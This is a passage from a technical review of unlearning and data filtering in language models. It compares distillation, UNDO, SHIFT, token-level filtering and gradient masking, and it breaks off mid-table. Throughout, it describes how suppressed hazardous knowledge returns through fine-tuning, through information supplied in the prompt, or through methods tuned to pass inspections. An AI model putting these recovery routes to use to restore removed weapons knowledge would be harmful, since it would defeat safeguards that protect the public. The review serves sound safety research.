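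The retraining also moved the weights almost straight along the line of the original unlearning. For task vectors, at least 91% of the size of the average change lay along that line. A random change to a rule's four weights would have about 42% of its size along the line on average, so random drift does not explain the rule's return.

The evidence that distillation removed the rule is good, but the distance of 1.013 is the weakest part of it. The new network started from different random weights, so its neurons would probably have ended up in a different order even if it had learned every rule. The stronger evidence is that the new network never saw examples of the unwanted rule and that retraining on the other rules rarely revived it. The rule came back in about 6% of cases when the rules shared inputs, near the end of the 60 rounds, and never when they shared none.

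The distilled network also failed to learn the rule when the retraining examples included it. This failure can't be evidence that the rule was missing, because a network without the rule should be able to learn it from examples. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network's weights were organised around the other rules, which made it hard to add another. A model can therefore resist retraining for reasons unrelated to removal.

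A language model's knowledge is much less tidy than a few logical rules, and Kodama and colleagues leave to future work whether their results apply to larger models.

### Knowledge outside the chosen vectors

Hong and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that were easy to find. Their 285 vectors are about 0.04% of those in the two models, and many concepts may have no vector of their own. They looked only at feed-forward layers, but attention layers, which move information between tokens, may also store facts. A single vector can mix several concepts, and rare facts may leave fainter traces. The concept vectors were used less for questions in German than for questions in English, so a model may rely partly on other weights for the same concept in another language.

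A readable vector is also weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer. The Harry Potter vector links "Harry" with "Herm", but the list of words doesn't show that Hermione is Harry's friend. Hong and colleagues therefore treat changing the vector as necessary for removing a concept, but not as proof that a method has removed it.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, also found traces of concepts in a model's embedding table, which holds the list of numbers that represents each token before any layer processes it. Their method, EMBER, looks for components shared by the embeddings of related tokens, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts those that belong to the unwanted concept. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it changed the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept, or about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

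The researchers tested EMBER on 18 concepts with four-option questions. RMU alone lowered the Llama model's average score from 84% to 23%, and adding EMBER lowered it only to 22%. But after they fine-tuned both versions on a few paragraphs about the concept, the score rose to 70% with RMU alone and to 47% with EMBER added. When they combined EMBER with a different method that edits the feed-forward layers, the score after retraining was 35%. The paragraphs may have taught the model some of the answers, but both versions were retrained in the same way, so the gap suggests that the embeddings helped the knowledge return.

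EMBER can also miss a copy of the information. Some models, such as Gemma 2, use the same table to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. The researchers edited only the copy used for reading, because even small changes to the scoring copy badly damaged the model's writing. In these models, someone could undo the edit by replacing the reading copy with the intact scoring copy.

### Inspection or retraining?

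In an online discussion of the held-out test from 2024, Roger advised caution about using inspections such as the concept-vector test to judge unlearning, especially when a method has been optimised to pass them. Roger had more confidence in retraining, because fine-tuning tends to recover knowledge that is present. Fine-tuning adjusts whichever weights improve the answers, so it doesn't depend on someone knowing where to look and how to interpret what is there, as inspection does.

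A developer who knows which vectors or layers an inspector will check can clean those and leave the knowledge elsewhere. Hong and colleagues' results support this concern. Direct damage scored by far the best on their inspection because it targeted the vector that the inspection measured, but it changed the model's answers about the concept less than any other method did. Patil and colleagues' fourth defence reduced the success of both inspections to about 2%, but it did not stop reworded questions from recovering the information.

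Some newer inspections don't depend on finding one vector. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on questions that name a concept with its activity on the same questions without the name. In ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but scattered for TOFU's invented authors. But the TOFU questions were about several people, which could cause some scatter even in a model that had learned about all of them.

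They then applied the measure to about 45 unlearned models. Models with more scatter tended to show less recovery when the prompt contained helpful context, but the correlation was only about 0.5, and its direction depended on the attack method. A developer may be able to use the measure to decide which models to test further, but not to certify that a concept is gone.

Testing a model by retraining it may teach it the answers. The test can also fail to recover knowledge if the unlearning method hides it behind a password or makes the model hard to fine-tune. Reading the weights doesn't add anything to them, so an intact concept vector is evidence of what unlearning left behind, even if retraining fails. Inspection can also show a developer where to make repairs, which a score after retraining cannot.

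The two kinds of test therefore work better together, provided that the developer doesn't tune the unlearning method to pass both. Even if both find nothing, the knowledge could still be stored in weights that nobody can interpret, in a form that the chosen retraining doesn't recover.

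## Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher's outputs, was the only method that seemed to remove a rule from Kodama and colleagues' small networks. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had already tried it with language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A student with random starting weights learned an unlearned model's behaviour, but usually not the hidden abilities that had made the unlearning easy to reverse.

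### Matching outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues pretrained their own small models, so they knew what was in each one's training data. In the language setting, they trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean web text, and aimed to remove Korean. In the arithmetic setting, they trained a model with 300 million weights on English text mixed with equations such as "12 + 7 = 19" and short word problems, which taught it the four basic operations. They aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They also trained an oracle for each setting, one on data without Korean and one on data without multiplication or division.

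They then trained the original model to copy the oracle's predictions on both the wanted and the unwanted material. This is an ideal case, in which unlearning gives exactly the outputs a developer would want. It isn't a practical method, because a developer who had an oracle could use it instead.

The training lowered the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they are identical:

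KL = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) ÷ q(x))

Here p(x) is the oracle's probability for token x, q(x) is the copying model's, and the sum covers every token. If the oracle gives three tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the copying model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.09 with natural logarithms. By the end of training, the divergence between the two models was close to zero.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same oracle. They then fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the language setting. They tried ten learning rates and used the best result at each point.

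| Model | Starting point | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, trained to copy the oracle | Weights that had learned the unwanted material | Fast |
| New model, trained to copy the oracle | Random weights | Slow |
| Oracle | Random weights | Slow |

Before the fine-tuning, these models gave almost the same outputs. So even a near-perfect match with an oracle's answers, the usual goal of unlearning, doesn't show that the weights have lost the unwanted knowledge. Copying an oracle doesn't make every model quick to relearn, since the new model also copied one and didn't relearn quickly.

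Some of the difference in speed could come from the original model's extra training. It had completed its own pretraining before it began to copy, so it had trained more than either of the others, and this might help a model learn anything faster. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the arrangement of a model's weights affects how fast it relearns, even when its outputs and the information it holds stay the same. Relearning speed is therefore only an indirect measure of what the weights contain. But the original model had learned from about a billion tokens of Korean, and the simplest explanation for its quick recovery is that much of this learning had survived.

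In a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee suggests that pretraining builds structure in the weights that supports many abilities at once, and that most unlearning methods change the weights too little to take that structure apart. If so, fine-tuning only has to reconnect the structure to the outputs, which takes far less training than rebuilding it.

### A student with random weights

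Developers don't have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used an unlearned model as the teacher. They tried the unlearning methods gradient difference, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every possible next token equal probability on forget-set text.

MaxEnt raised the average loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, so the unlearned model did little better on Korean than random guessing. In arithmetic, MaxEnt lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

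The researchers then trained a student with random weights to imitate the unlearned model on all of the original pretraining data, including the Korean text or the multiplication and division problems. The student learned the wanted behaviour. When they fine-tuned it on the unwanted material, it usually relearned that material much more slowly than its teacher did. This attack was so severe that even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% under it, as the researchers note in the online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, so it is more useful to compare the student's relearning speed with the oracle's than with zero.

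The student learns only from the teacher's probabilities, not from its weights, which may still hold nearly everything the original model knew about Korean. If the teacher treats all tokens as about equally likely after a Korean phrase, its probabilities give the student almost no information about which word comes next. The student learns to produce the same nearly even probabilities, and its weights never develop the structure that would make Korean quick to relearn.

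Printing and rescanning a badly redacted page works similarly. The scanner builds a new file from the visible page alone, so nobody has to find the hidden text in the old file. Distillation has the same advantage over editing particular weights, because a developer doesn't need to know where the teacher stores the unwanted knowledge.

Rescanning a redacted page doesn't help if the rectangle leaves some letters visible. Distillation can similarly fail if the unlearning method didn't fully suppress a skill. RMU had suppressed multiplication and division poorly, and the student distilled from the RMU model relearned them quickly.

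A developer might instead leave the teacher unchanged and remove the forget set from the texts used for distillation. Foote gives an example of why this can fail. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer does not want the student to learn about one of them. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions that city, but keeps a harmless sentence about the data centre in the other. When the teacher predicts the last word of that sentence, it gives both cities a high probability, so the student learns about both. In a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, a student trained on filtered texts still did well on the forget set. Filtering worked better in the language setting, probably because Korean and English texts have little in common.

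### What else a teacher's outputs can carry

A teacher's outputs can carry traces of its traits, much as a scan can preserve the width of a redacted word. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from teacher outputs that seem unrelated to it. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers written by an owl-preferring teacher starts to prefer owls. Lee argues in a post that a fresh student would not pick up traits this way because they pass only between models with the same starting weights.

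That now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences can also pass between models that began with different weights. When students learned from number lists, this transfer was much weaker than between copies of the same model. The researchers measured the share of students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. When the teacher and student came from the same model, this share was 97%, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. It fell to 19%, with a median increase of 0.8 points, when the models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as Lee and colleagues' students did, coming from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

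Tang and colleagues also tried students taken from early in pretraining. A student from step 2,000 of 143,000 acquired almost no preference from a well-trained teacher, but students from step 4,000 onwards could acquire one. This supports Lee's argument only in part, because a student that begins with random weights may reach the stage at which it can pick up such signals during a full distillation.

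The amount of data also matters. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught teachers to prefer each of 16 animals. The intended animal stood out from all the alternatives in 2 of the 16 cases with 1,000 examples from the teacher, and in 14 with 40,000 examples. Copying a whole language model takes far more data than this.

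These preferences are simple, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on part of a new skill in a model with 35 billion weights. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a tiny random neural network, which took 50,000 examples. They then trained a student, starting from the same base model, on the teacher's ordinary text with all digits and task-related words filtered out. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student needed the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens. A student that saw only the words the teacher had chosen explained none of the variation.

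These experiments show that reading a training text is a poor way to judge what a student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for its words. They don't show that a student can pick up knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, because none of the teachers had unlearned anything and all of them showed the preference or skill when asked.

Memorised text seems to pass on much less easily. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a study from Meta, found that a student model inherited only 2% of its teacher's memorisation but recovered 78% of the teacher's generalisation advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. This is encouraging for a publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing articles word for word, but less relevant to removing a general ability like speaking Korean.

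### Damaging a model and repairing it

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training a student from random weights took about as much computation as pretraining. They therefore looked for a cheaper method between ordinary unlearning and a completely fresh start. They called it UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). After suppressing the unwanted knowledge, they damage a copy of the model by changing every weight:

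θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and θ_perturbed is the damaged copy's. N is random noise of the kind developers use to initialize a new model's weights, and β sets its size. α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old weights to replace. The copy is identical to the unlearned model when α is 0, and when α is 1 none of the old weights remain and the method is the same as distillation into a random network.

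Suppose a weight is 0.5, its noise value is 0.2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The undamaged unlearned model is then the teacher for the damaged copy. Distillation continues until the copy recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

In this example, nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight rather than from the noise. Shrinking alone doesn't delete anything, because anyone who knew α could recover the old weight by dividing by 1 − α. Any removal must therefore happen mostly during distillation, as the damaged weights move to new values. According to Lee's post, enough damage seems necessary for robust unlearning but doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone.

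Lee and colleagues scored robustness on a scale from 0, for a model that relearned as easily as one that had undergone ordinary unlearning, to 1, for a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. In the language setting, both robustness and the computation required rose steadily with α, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, clear improvements began at an α of about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining and used 60–80% of the computation, not counting the pretraining already done. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the forget set could be small.

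Roger, who had helped design the held-out test, called these results "underwhelming" in the online discussion. Reaching even 50% robustness took about 30% of the computation needed for retraining, whereas Roger had thought 1% might be enough for near-complete robustness. Roger also questioned the saving on labels, since a developer could train a classifier on a small labelled sample and use it to label the rest of the data.

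The researchers replied that no earlier method had let developers choose a point between ordinary unlearning and full retraining. They also thought AI companies could distil more efficiently. One participant had expected distillation to cost about a tenth as much as pretraining, and one researcher suggested that it looked expensive here partly because the original models had been pretrained so briefly. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

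### A weaker result on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP, using Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion weights. They first suppressed the biology or cybersecurity knowledge with RMU or MaxEnt, then shrank the weights with α at 0.25 and no noise. UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn in every combination of subject and method, even under the most effective of several fine-tuning attacks.

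However, it lowered general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, by 4.88% on average. Other methods could reach a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge, so UNDO had lost the clear advantage it had in the smaller experiments. Stronger damage would probably have made the model more robust, but the researchers couldn't repair it:

| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
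| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At 0.6, the model did no better than chance. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to train Gemma. In the language setting, repairing a model after damage at 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the strongest results come only from models with at most 300 million weights and fairly simple divisions between wanted and unwanted material.

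Lee's post concludes more generally that it may be impossible to make unlearning robust without a lot of compute, because the compute needed depends on how much of a model's structure has to change. Xiao and colleagues' later results count somewhat against this, because their method resisted retraining without building a new network. But they retrained the model on other facts. Lee and colleagues retrained theirs on the unwanted material itself, which is a harder test that Xiao's method could still fail.

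### Shrinking and healing

UNDO damages all the weights, including those that support wanted abilities. *Distance Is Not Enough* instead proposes setting to zero only the weights that matter for the forget set but not much for the retain set. Its experiments suggest that resistance to relearning depends more on which weights change than on how far they move overall.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, describe a method called SHIFT, which uses temporary damage to estimate what an oracle would predict. It applies when a developer has fine-tuned a model on both wanted and unwanted texts and still has the weights from before the fine-tuning. The developer first makes a temporary copy:

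copy = Heal(θ − ρ·(θ − θ_b))

Here θ is the model's weights after fine-tuning, θ_b is its weights before fine-tuning, and ρ is the fraction of the change to undo, set at one half in the main experiments. "Heal" means briefly training the shrunken copy on the retain set.

Suppose fine-tuning raised two weights from 0, the first to 4 entirely because of the retained texts and the second to 2 entirely because of the forgotten texts. Undoing half of each change gives 2 and 1. Healing restores the first weight to 4 but leaves the second at 1. An oracle would have 4 and 0, so the copy has moved halfway to the oracle, and undoing all of each change before healing would reach it. Real weights don't separate this neatly, but Luong and Chen prove that the same reasoning holds if a model's outputs change in proportion to its weights and healing runs to completion.

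SHIFT uses the healed copy only to estimate the oracle's predictions. It compares the copy's predictions on the forget set with the current model's, enlarges the differences to get the estimate, and trains the current model to match it. It repeats this for four rounds. Keeping the copy instead, also for four rounds, brought one model slightly closer to the oracle on the forget set, but its score for general usefulness fell to 0.573, compared with 0.705 for SHIFT.

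On TOFU, with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, SHIFT's scores differed from the oracle's by an average of 0.019 on four measures of forgetting, each on a scale from 0 to 1. NPO, the next best of eleven other methods, differed by 0.071. The researchers then retrained the 1-billion-weight models on half of the forgotten authors and tested them on the other half. SHIFT stayed within 0.008 of an oracle that had received the same retraining, which was at least 2.4 times closer than any other method.

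SHIFT did less well on the MUSE news articles. The model mostly stopped reciting them but could still answer many questions about them. Its word-for-word recall fell from 0.579 to 0.235, near the oracle's 0.202. Its score on questions about the forgotten articles fell only from 0.644 to 0.572, while the oracle scored 0.328, so about three quarters of the gap between the original model and the oracle remained.

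SHIFT also trains the existing model rather than a fresh one, so by Lee's explanation, much of the old structure should survive. SHIFT may have done well in the relearning test on TOFU because facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to erase than those learned in pretraining. It usually can't be applied to pretrained knowledge, because there may be no earlier version of the model that lacks it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) avoids this problem by suppressing unwanted knowledge during pretraining, an approach Roger had suggested in the discussion of UNDO.

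## Keeping the information out of training, and what a model can still work out

Deleting a sentence from a Word file before converting it to PDF is safer than trying to remove it from the PDF afterwards. Developers can similarly filter a model's training data, leaving out the texts that contain the unwanted knowledge before pretraining starts. If the filter catches all of them, the result is an oracle model.

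*The WMDP Benchmark* warned that fine-tuning could undo filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much fine-tuning that would take.

### Filtering biology out of 550 billion tokens

The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text that excluded documents related to biological weapons.

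The filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and a program searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then check the rest and let through those that only shared vocabulary with the hazardous ones. Searching for words takes very little computation, and the classifier processed less than a tenth of the documents, so the filter used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

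The keyword search flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens. The researchers removed them all without using the classifier, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text. For the last 50 billion tokens, which included more specialised material, they compared two filters. The keyword search alone removed 9.36% of the documents, while the search and classifier together removed 4.96%. The filtered models read some of the remaining text twice, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

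WMDP turned out to be a poor test of whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so that it never sees the options side by side.

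The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original WMDP biology test. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder test and showed no clear loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that redirects a model's internal activity on forget-set text. Che and colleagues had tested it under the name representation rerouting. The table summarises the results:

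| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Better than no safeguard | Slightly better than filtering |
| Questions without visible options | Same as guessing | Slightly worse than filtering |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No knowledge gained | Knowledge soon returned |
| Fine-tuning on related biology papers | Some knowledge gained, but still well below the unfiltered model | Knowledge returned much sooner |
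| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model used it | Model mostly failed to use it |
| Fine-tuning and answer supplied together | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |

The Wikipedia result shows most clearly how the two methods differ. General articles contain little of the specialised biology in the test, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must still have been in the weights, whereas the filtered models had none to recover.

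The biology papers did contain the missing knowledge, so that test measured how long it takes to teach a filtered model the subject. The researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier post-training safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

But 10,000 steps is not very many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get, because WMDP's material was expensive to create and genuinely hazardous material might require rarer expertise. No one knows how much such material an attacker would need.

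They also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to teach the truth than a model that knew nothing. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

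### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning about a subject in training, but the model can still use information about that subject in a prompt. To test this, the researchers used 1,000 paper abstracts to create questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

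Circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination resisted attacks in which the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by filtering the training data, then connecting the model to a database of sensitive research only for approved users, such as biologists. The weakness is more serious when the weights are public, because the developer can't control what people put in the prompt.

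In 2025, the researchers thought that supplying the information to a model would give an attacker little extra help, since anyone who could find it could read it without a model. In autumn 2026, the lead author wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026) that this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the previous summer. O'Brien knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that automate experiments, and an agent might similarly help someone apply hazardous information they already have. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for models with public weights, and worries that the 2025 paper painted "a too rosy picture".

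### Filtering words instead of documents

A model can learn from fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either leave such fragments in or discard a lot of harmless text with them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens. They tried to keep medicine out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving related subjects such as biology. A classifier used the surrounding text to judge whether each token was medical, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing. In one version, the medical words stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced those words with a placeholder, in effect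 redacting the training data.

Redacting the words worked better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained on redacted text predicted medical articles only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest models trained on filtered text scored about the same as guessing.

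Rathi and Radford found that the model trained on redacted text was easier to train to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered model, although knowing nothing about a subject might be expected to make this harder. After refusal training, it refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

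The researchers think a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but not to treat parts of it differently. For example, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Steering knowledge into weights that a developer can delete

Any filter depends on labels, which are never perfect across billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The paper's method, selective gradient masking, came out of an Anthropic research programme. It keeps the unwanted texts in the training data but is meant to confine what the model learns from them to a small set of weights.

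Training normally changes every weight according to the gradient, which shows how each weight affects the loss. Shilov and colleagues reserve some weights in every layer for the unwanted subject, then treat the text according to its label:

| Label | While the model reads the text | When training changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights change |
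| Wanted | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
| Uncertain | All weights are active | All weights can change |

Suppose training on a biology article would raise an ordinary weight by 0.03 and a reserved weight by 0.05. If the article is labeled "unwanted", masking cancels the change to the ordinary weight, so only the reserved weight changes. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

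The method also works on some text that was left unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, the model uses them for unlabelled biology articles too, so training on those articles mostly changes the reserved weights.

The researchers tested this by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without the right label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect remained. A filter that missed the same text would have let all 144 million tokens into training. The remaining effect shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

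With perfect labels, there would be little reason to prefer masking to filtering. When 1% of the Spanish text was not labeled as Spanish, masking removed Spanish nearly as well as perfect filtering did, but the model's English was only about as good as that of an ordinary filtered model 80% of the way through training.

A second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, and compared masking with two filters. One filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. With masking, reaching the same general performance took about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training.

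The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology until they caught up with an unfiltered model:

| Method | Steps to catch up | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was therefore no harder to reverse than strict filtering, but it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In these tests, document filtering took about seven times as much text to reverse as RMU. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, it took only 1.5 times as much as RMU, while redacting the medical words took 13 times as much. Filtering's advantage over RMU depends on the subject, the model and how the filter works.

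With masking, the developer knows which weights to delete to remove unwanted knowledge, much as someone redacting a PDF can locate the object to delete. One training run also produces two models, so a company could keep the version with biology knowledge for medical researchers and release the other.

However, the method has to be in place from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied it to parts newly added to a model that had already learned the unwanted material. After the researchers deleted those parts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, because masking controls where new knowledge is stored but doesn't remove knowledge already in the old weights. The study's fuller method moved more of the knowledge into the new parts, but still needed a separate clean-up step after deletion.

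Shilov and colleagues tested only small models and measured how well they predicted text, not what they could do. The researchers also expect a masked model to use unwanted information supplied in the prompt, as the filtered models did.

### What developers say about their own filters

Filtering, like masking, requires a developer to choose the unwanted subjects before training. Anyone who discovers a problem later has to retrain the model or fall back on unlearning.

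Several companies say they filter hazardous material, but they usually give little detail. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. The article quotes OpenAI's statement that it had reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information in a model with public weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that companies' documentation often omits how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to do it.

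In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about the same four kinds of weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' accuracy above random guessing fell by 33%. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 55% to 45% would be a reduction of that size. The models kept their useful abilities, but they also kept much of the capability that the filter was meant to prevent.

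When the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor.

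Filtering raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0% but left most of the ability intact. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak". One likely reason is that Moonshot wanted to keep general programming skills, which overlap heavily with those needed for hacking. The specialised biology in WMDP is easier to separate from other knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as writing insults requires no particular fact and can develop from many kinds of text.

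A model with enough general knowledge might also work out what the filter removed. A commenter on *Deep Ignorance* argued that a capable model could reconstruct hazardous knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry, and that preventing this would damage its general knowledge or its reasoning. The small models in the study were probably too weak to reconstruct it this way. *Open Technical Problems* lists the question as unresolved, and it matters more as models improve.

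### Inferring a removed fact from its relatives

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a developer tries to make a model forget a single fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley, who are brother and sister in the Harry Potter books. A model that has lost this fact may still retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is their father, which is enough to infer that they are siblings.

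Suppose the model also knows that Molly is their mother and that she is married to Arthur. The table gives an invented level of confidence for each fact:

| Fact | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.90 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.70 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.80 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.90 |
| Arthur and Molly are married | 0.95 |

An inference needs every fact along its path, so the researchers define the confidence of a path P as that of its weakest fact:

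C(P) = min u(t), over all facts t in P

where u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. The path through Arthur has a confidence of 0.70, and the path through Molly 0.80. The researchers require unlearning to bring the model's confidence in the target fact, and in every path that supports it, down to a chosen threshold.

Unlearning all five supporting facts would do this but destroy more knowledge than necessary. Wang and colleagues instead look for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path from Ron to Ginny. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to keep high-confidence facts.

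In this example, cutting the weaker fact from each parent's path removes a total weight of 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50. But the model could still work out that Ron's father is married to Ginny's mother, which strongly suggests that Ron and Ginny are siblings or step-siblings. The lowest-weight cut that also breaks this path removes both facts about Ginny's parents, with a total weight of 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60.

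The model then has to forget who Ginny's parents are, although nobody asked for that. The same problem arises with each of the family's five other children. If the model knows that Fred is a brother of both Ron and Ginny, for example, it has to forget one of those facts too. Even then, a question that gives Ron's and Ginny's full names contains a clue, because they have the same surname. Changing the weights can't remove that clue, just as deleting a redacted name doesn't remove the gap, whose width helps a reader guess the name.

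### Cutting the paths in a real model

A real model has no table of facts, so the researchers first have to find the paths. Starting from Ron, they ask the model for related people and things, then ask how each one is connected to him. They also look for names that appear in the model's intermediate layers but not in its answers. They repeat this from each new name until they reach Ginny or a maximum path length. A second language model then checks whether the facts on each path support the target. The researchers keep the paths whose facts the original model can recall, calculate the cut, and apply an existing unlearning method to the target and the facts in the cut.

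They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, using two models with 27 and 31 billion weights. The table shows the results with NPO. The path score is 0 if the model's confidence in the supporting paths hasn't changed and 1 if every path is broken. Local knowledge is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same:

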